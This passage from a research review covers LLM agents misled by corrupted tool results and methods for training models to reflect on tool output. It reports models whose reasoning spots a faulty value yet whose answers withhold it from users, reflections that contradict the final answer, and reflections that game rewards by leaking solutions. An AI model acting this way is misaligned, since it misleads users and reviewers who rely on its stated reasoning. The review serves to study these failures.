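The check caught every bad result because the corruption was random and two wrong results rarely matched. If the tool had returned the same wrong result each time, two wrong results would have matched just as two true ones do. With 70% corruption, 49% of queries would then have produced a matching wrong pair and 9% a matching true pair, so about five in six accepted results would have been wrong. The calculator in the GSM8K pilot had this kind of fault, because the software stored each wrong value and returned it whenever the agent repeated the calculation.

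*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 14 newer models, in which the errors stayed fixed. For each of 418 factual questions, the researchers chose one wrong answer, often one that had once been true, and had another model rewrite the search results to support it. The agent could search without limit, but a new query usually led to the same wrong answer on other pages. On average, the models gave that answer in 68.0% of the runs in which they had encountered it.

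Some of this trust is reasonable. If every result names a different chancellor from the one a model gives without searching, the model's training data may well be out of date. But the models also switched away from correct answers that can't change. Without searching, all 14 correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. On questions with permanent answers that models could get right without a tool, they adopted the wrong answer 53.9% of the time.

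Yang and colleagues compared two instructions in six of the models that come closer to a critique and a re-query. One told the model to compare the search result with its own knowledge and the terms of the question, and to base its answer on that comparison. The other told it to send a substantially different query if a result conflicted with its knowledge. They wrote similar instructions for two other tools, a second language model that summarised documents the agent couldn't read and a code executor that multiplied every number in its output by a wrong factor.

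The table shows changes from the original prompt in percentage points. Lower adoption of wrong results and higher accuracy when the tool is right are both improvements.

| Tool | Wrong results adopted: compare | Wrong results adopted: query again | Accuracy with a correct tool: compare | Accuracy with a correct tool: query again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | −5.3 | −4.0 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
| Document summaries | −9.8 | −4.0 | −4.5 | +1.8 |
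| Code executor | −9.0 | −9.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The instruction to compare was clearly better than the instruction to query again at stopping false summaries, probably because asking for a summary again returned identical text. The two instructions had similar effects for search and code. Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to query again because it reduced adoption of misleading results without making the models less accurate when the tool was right.

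For search, though, almost all of the drop in accuracy from the instruction to compare comes from one model, Qwen3-30B. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a point. With the instruction to compare, Qwen3-30B also saw a corrupted result on only 204 of the 418 questions, against 381 with the instruction to query again. It probably skipped many searches and so had no results to compare on those questions.

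Results for the code executor varied just as much between models. The instruction to compare lowered adoption by 25.1 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 7.1 for GPT-5.4 nano, while the instruction to query again lowered it by 7.4 points for mini and 29.1 for nano. Running the same calculation twice would have given the same wrong number. But the fault affected every number the program printed, so an agent could have found it by printing a value it already knew.

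The instruction to query again also requires the model to assess the result, since it has to notice a conflict first, although it doesn't have to write the assessment down. The experiment therefore compares two ways for the model to respond once it suspects a problem.

Labels on individual results had a similarly small effect. When Yang and colleagues marked every corrupted search result as having low reliability and told the models to take this into account, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. When they marked the same results as highly reliable, adoption was 74.9%.

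Newer and larger models have the same problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they saw it. In the main test, larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results than smaller ones. However, *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that when the tool was a neural network trained to classify items in a graph, stronger language models followed its output more completely, even when they had better alternatives.

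### Doubt in the text and confidence in the answer

Zhang and colleagues found that hedging words in the agent's first step were associated with failure. They conclude that an agent can sound doubtful and still follow misleading evidence. The association alone is weak support for this, because a ReAct agent writes its first thought before it has seen any result, so hedging there may only mean that the question is hard.

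Yang and colleagues have better evidence, because they examined what the models wrote after receiving wrong results. They looked at runs in which two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the code executor's wrong number as their answer. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned some problem with the output in 88% of its runs and contained the correct value in 73%. For the larger model, the figures were 96% and 64%. Yet only 12 of the 528 final answers warned the user. Some of the problems mentioned were minor, such as rounding, but a model that has already written down the correct value should report it.

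One possible reason is that the models gave priority to the prompt's instruction to use the executor. When six models received the same wrong numbers from the user instead of a tool, they adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the executor. The models had no tool when the numbers came from the user, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the source. It does suggest that models can easily reject these numbers when they aren't using a tool.

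The count of doubtful runs includes only runs that ended with the wrong number, so it omits those in which doubt prevented the error. Longer reasoning seemed to help overall. The reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3 model adopted 63.1% of the wrong search answers, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary version. For the larger model, the rates were 57.7% and 75.7%. The versions were trained separately, so the reasoning text may not be the only cause of the difference.

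In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no such protection when they tested more varied faults, including failed calls, truncated replies and misleading content. On 500 questions sampled from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, these faults lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 8 percentage points with or without extended reasoning. GLM-4.6 lost 8 points without extended reasoning and 11 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8 without it and 5 with it. Qwen3-Max lost 7 points without it and 16 with it, but still scored higher with reasoning (33%) than without (24%).

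Wang and colleagues report that, in the reasoning they read, models often treated the misleading content as important and built an explanation around it. That may account for some of the losses, but a failed or truncated reply lacks information that reasoning cannot supply.

The type of tool also affects how much confidence a model states in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B to state its confidence when answering directly, when prompted to use a tool, and after training to use that tool. They averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

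| Test and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500, code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. Search made the model more confident in wrong answers, while code made it less confident in them. The same happened on one other set of search questions and two other sets of mathematics problems. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a search nearly always returns something, which the model takes as support, whereas a faulty program often produces an error message.

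If so, the benefit depends on the interpreter reporting an error, and Gou and colleagues found that it reported none for most of the wrong GSM8K programs. The comparison also covers only one small model, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6% when merely prompted to use code. Even after training with the interpreter, the model gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 89%.

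## Training models to reflect on tool results

CRITIC relies on hand-written examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Later researchers instead trained models to reflect, which let them reward reflections that came before a success. Training also gives researchers another way to test whether the written reflections matter, by comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them.

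### Manufactured failures

*ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) trains a model that looks at images and calls tools such as web search, a file reader and a Python interpreter. Such agents are usually trained on successful runs, which seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Zhang and Shou therefore took correct steps from successful runs and introduced errors by changing the tool or its arguments. For each altered step, GPT-4o wrote a reflection containing the type of error, a quotation from the tool's output as evidence, and a plan for fixing the problem. The original step served as the correction.

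In one of the 16,552 records, a user asks how many calories are in the smoothie in a photograph. The spoiled call queries the image tool about the fruits and utensils on the table, and the output lists a cutting board, a sliced banana and a knife. The reflection quotes this list and contains a proposal to query the tool about the glass instead. The corrected call queries the tool about the ingredients visible in the smoothie.

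Some of the tool outputs seem to be invented. Zhang and Shou write that they ran the spoiled calls to obtain real failures, but in the prompt in their appendix, they give GPT-4o the correct call and ask it to write the failed call, the tool's output and the reflection together. The output in the smoothie record ends with a remark that the smoothie glass "is not described", a hint that a real image tool is unlikely to give. In another record, the call contains a misspelled file name, which should cause a file error, yet the output describes red and yellow traffic signs. A model trained on such records may learn to rely on clues that real tools don't provide.

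### Rewarding the reflection

The model first learns to imitate the reflections and corrections. Reinforcement learning, which makes text more likely if it earns a high reward, then compares five attempts at the same step. An attempt ends if its first tool call succeeds. Otherwise the model writes a reflection and makes a second call. The reward is

$$R = S - 0.1\,C,$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $C$ grows with the length of the reflection. The training signal for each attempt, called its advantage, is its reward minus the average of the five.

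Suppose two attempts succeed immediately, one succeeds after a reflection penalized 0.05 for its length, and two fail despite equally long reflections. The average reward is 0.57, so the advantages are 0.43 for the immediate successes, 0.38 for the recovery and −0.62 for the failures. Everything the model wrote in the recovered attempt gets the same advantage of 0.38. The reflection gets it whether or not it guided the second call, and by the published formula the failed first call gets it too. The length penalty discourages useless text, but it is small compared with the reward for success.

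After training, a fixed rule makes the model reflect if the tool reports an error, if the tool returns nothing, or if the model gave its latest call a lower probability than its earlier calls in the same run. The third condition is meant to catch wrong results that arrive without an error message. In Zhang and Shou's formula, confidence depends only on the call and what came before it, not on the tool's reply, so the rule can catch a misleading reply only if the model was already unsure about the call. This contradicts their explanation of the smoothie case, that the model's confidence was low because the output didn't mention the smoothie.

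### Scores with and without reflection text

Zhang and Shou tested the method on two benchmarks. GTA has 229 tasks based on images such as menus and receipts. GAIA's questions come in three levels of difficulty and often require reading documents or searching the web. All the versions below start from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | GTA | GAIA |
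|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, no reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 17.0 |
| Error records with reflections, no reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 19.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without reflection text | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with free-form reflection | 65.3 | 21.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with structured reflection | 67.7 | 23.4 |

On GTA, training without any reflection text produces most of the improvement. Free-form reflection adds 0.8 points, or about two tasks, and the three-part structure adds another 2.3, or about five. These small gains may come from the error records rather than the reflection text, because the version without reflections was trained only on successful runs, while the other two were also trained on the error records. A fairer comparison would use the same records with the reflections deleted, leaving the failed call, the tool's output and the correction.

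The GAIA score of 18.9 is probably wrong. By level of difficulty, the model without reflections scored 36.8, 18.1 and 3.8, and the model with free-form reflections scored 37.3, 18.0 and 4.2. Differences this small can't produce an overall gain of 2.5 points, whatever the mix of questions. Judging by the separate levels, free-form reflection made almost no difference on GAIA. Structured reflection beat no reflection by 2.2, 0.6 and 1.1 points, so its overall advantage can be at most 2.2 points, half the gap between the totals.

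The comparison between structured and free-form reflection is the best controlled, because both versions learned from the same records. Requiring the model to quote its evidence may help it choose the next call. But both versions had learned the three-part structure from those records, so the free-form version may have done worse partly because it had to depart from that structure.

### Replacing the reflection with the raw attempt

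In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test. Their model attempts a task, receives the outcome and, if it did not get full marks, writes a reflection. It then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. This resembles Reflexion, except that reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection. The model also learns to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone, so that it can work without a reflection after training.

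In the version without reflections, the model still gets a second attempt, but it sees only the complete record of its first attempt, including the feedback, and a general instruction to use that record to do better. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B on three tasks. Two are grid puzzles in which the model isn't told the rules or what the symbols mean. In FrozenLake it has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. The third is HotpotQA with a Wikipedia search tool.

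The full method also stores successful reflections for use on later tasks. The table shows average test rewards, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Reflections not stored | No reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
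| Olmo-3, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The full method beat the version without reflections in all six cases. But a model that writes no reflections also has none to store, so the last two columns give a fairer comparison. On the puzzles, scores were 0.10 to 0.28 higher with reflection. On HotpotQA, the gain was 0.08 for Qwen3 and only 0.01 for Olmo-3, whose score without stored reflections was the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each puzzle test had 100 layouts, so the smallest puzzle gain, Olmo-3's 0.10 on FrozenLake, could be chance. The larger gains are less likely to be, though repeating the training might also give somewhat different scores.

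Reflection explains only part of the most striking result, the rise in Qwen3's Sokoban score from 0.06 to 0.87. The score still reached 0.59 without reflections, so about two thirds of the gain came from the second attempt, the record of the first one and the practice in reproducing successes.

On FrozenLake, by contrast, Qwen3 scored only 0.60 with the raw record of its first attempt, compared with 0.86 with ordinary reinforcement learning. With reflections that weren't stored, it only got back to 0.86. Verma's small code models also did worse when they could see their failed programs, so reflection may help partly by replacing a harmful record with a short text. A second attempt with neither the record nor a reflection would test this, but Shi and colleagues didn't include one.

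These reflections are also quite different from a critique of one answer. On the puzzles, the model writes a "Master Rulebook" with headings for the meaning of each symbol, the effect of each action and the best strategies. The headings list what the model needs to work out, unlike the general instruction in the comparison. A rulebook is useful when the rules are unknown and apply to every puzzle. On HotpotQA, the model already knows how to search, and what it learns about one question rarely helps with the next.

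Storing reflections helped Qwen3 on FrozenLake but made no difference on its other two tasks. Olmo-3 scored 0.04 lower with storage on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that stored mistakes may have misled Olmo-3, the weaker model, but such a small difference on 100 puzzles is weak evidence.

They also found that when the model reflected on successes as well as failures, it sometimes wrote shortcuts that solved only the current task, and training became unstable. Such a reflection earns a full reward because it gives away the solution, even though it contains no lesson for other tasks.

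### Learning from text that is later removed

Other methods also use written advice during training and then remove it. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model diagnoses a failed run and restarts from the step where it went wrong, with the diagnosis as guidance. The training data keeps the corrected steps but omits the guidance, so the model has to learn to make the correction without it.

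Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, applied the same idea to faulty tools. They collected 24,510 real error messages, inserted failures of the same kinds into simulated services, and compared successful and failed runs to extract written recovery rules. They then used these rules to produce successful continuations, deleted the rules, and trained Qwen3-8B on the continuations.

On simulated customer-service tasks with faulty tools, the trained model scored 38.4%, compared with 14.1% for the original Qwen3-8B and 20.8% for EnvScaler-8B, a similar model trained mostly with reliable tools. It also scored highest with working tools, so part of its lead reflects general skill. It kept 62% of its score when the tools became faulty, while the other two kept 54% and 55%. A broader set of tool and user faults derailed 28.5% of its runs, compared with 56.1% for the original model and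 44.8% for EnvScaler-8B. Dong and colleagues removed one kind of training example at a time and found that each contributed, but they didn't remove the written reflection alone, so their results don't show whether it caused the gains.

### Too much reflection

*REIN* shows how training to reflect can go too far. The model uses no tools. It reasons towards a draft answer, writes an assessment of the draft, and then either answers or replies "I don't know". Huang and colleagues call the assessment a reflection, although it does the job of a critique in CRITIC. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with one, two or three nested cycles of reflection and correction. Their published rates for GSM8K translate into these percentages of all problems:

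| Cycles of reflection | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 10.5 | 11.6 |

With three cycles, the model approved 6% of its wrong drafts instead of 11%, but its accuracy fell by 7.1 points. About three quarters of that loss came from additional unanswered problems and the rest from additional wrong answers. Huang and colleagues call this overcorrection. The model became more likely to reject drafts in general without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

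Even a single reflection improved accuracy very little. Across four benchmarks, the trained model's drafts were right on 2,454 of 3,220 questions and its final answers on 2,481. It corrected 82 wrong drafts, made 22 right ones wrong and withdrew another 33 right ones. The main benefit was that it replaced 210 wrong drafts with "I don't know".

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of rewarding accurate verdicts in the reflection. They trained two versions of the model with rewards for right answers and for following the required format, and also rewarded one of them whenever its reflection correctly judged whether the draft was right. On GSM8K, that version approved 19% of its wrong drafts, compared with 28% for the other. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 85.2% compared with 84.6%, a difference of about eight problems. The better verdicts could still help a person decide whether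 to trust the model's answer.

The complete method's verdicts also needed only one run of the model, yet they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as checking agreement among 16 samples. On GSM8K, the verdicts had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for sample agreement. On harder mathematics problems, the figures were 0.786 and 0.792.

### What a critique gives a human reviewer

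A person who sees only a final answer has to redo the work to check it. With a critique and its tool results, the reader can more quickly check whether the model ran the search, whether the page supports the claim, and whether the program returned the number in the answer. The tool results are the most valuable part because the model didn't write them. If the model misreads a search result in its critique, as with the Tennessee football team, the attached result contains the text that contradicts the critique.

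ReGRPO's structure makes one of these checks easy to automate, since software can confirm that the quoted evidence occurs in the tool's output. Zhang and Shou applied such a check to their training records. But a genuine quotation may not support the diagnosis it accompanies. In the record with the misspelled file name, the reflection quotes the description of the traffic signs and then attributes the error to the file name. The diagnosis is right, but the misspelling appears in the call rather than the quotation, so a reviewer needs to see both.

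A separate model could do some of the checking, and with tools it could gather evidence that the first model had overlooked. But a reviewer who relied on such a checker would also accept every error it missed, and the checker in Leni's spreadsheet system missed most errors.

It is harder to know whether the critique contributed to the correction. In CRITIC's arithmetic transcripts, the model sometimes wrote a wrong or incomplete critique and then a correct program. The reverse happens in one *REIN* transcript, where the model is asked to solve $x^2 - 4 = 0$ and gives only 2 in its draft. It writes in its reflection that this is wrong because there are two roots, 2 and −2, but still gives 2 as its final answer. A reviewer who read only the reflection would think the model had fixed the mistake.

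Training doesn't remove this gap if it rewards a reflection for the success of the next attempt, as in ReGRPO and Experiential Reinforcement Learning. *REIN* rewards the model for judging correctly whether the draft is right, regardless of the final answer. That is closer to what a reviewer needs, but the reward doesn't cover the reasons the model gives for its verdict.

A direct test of whether the critique causes the correction would keep the draft and the tool results fixed, then delete the critique or replace it with one that gives a different diagnosis. If the model still makes the same correction, the critique didn't cause it. Huang and colleagues say that they altered reflections in this way, but they report only counts of how drafts turned into final answers. The comparison in Experiential Reinforcement Learning shows that reflections affected what the models learned on average, but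 not that any particular reflection explains the attempt after it.

Experiential Reinforcement Learning aims to train the model to avoid the mistake on its first attempt, without writing a reflection. This saves computation, and most users want a better first attempt. But methods like this leave the reviewer without a written account of what the model checked or changed, so the reviewer has to rely on the record of its tool calls and their results.
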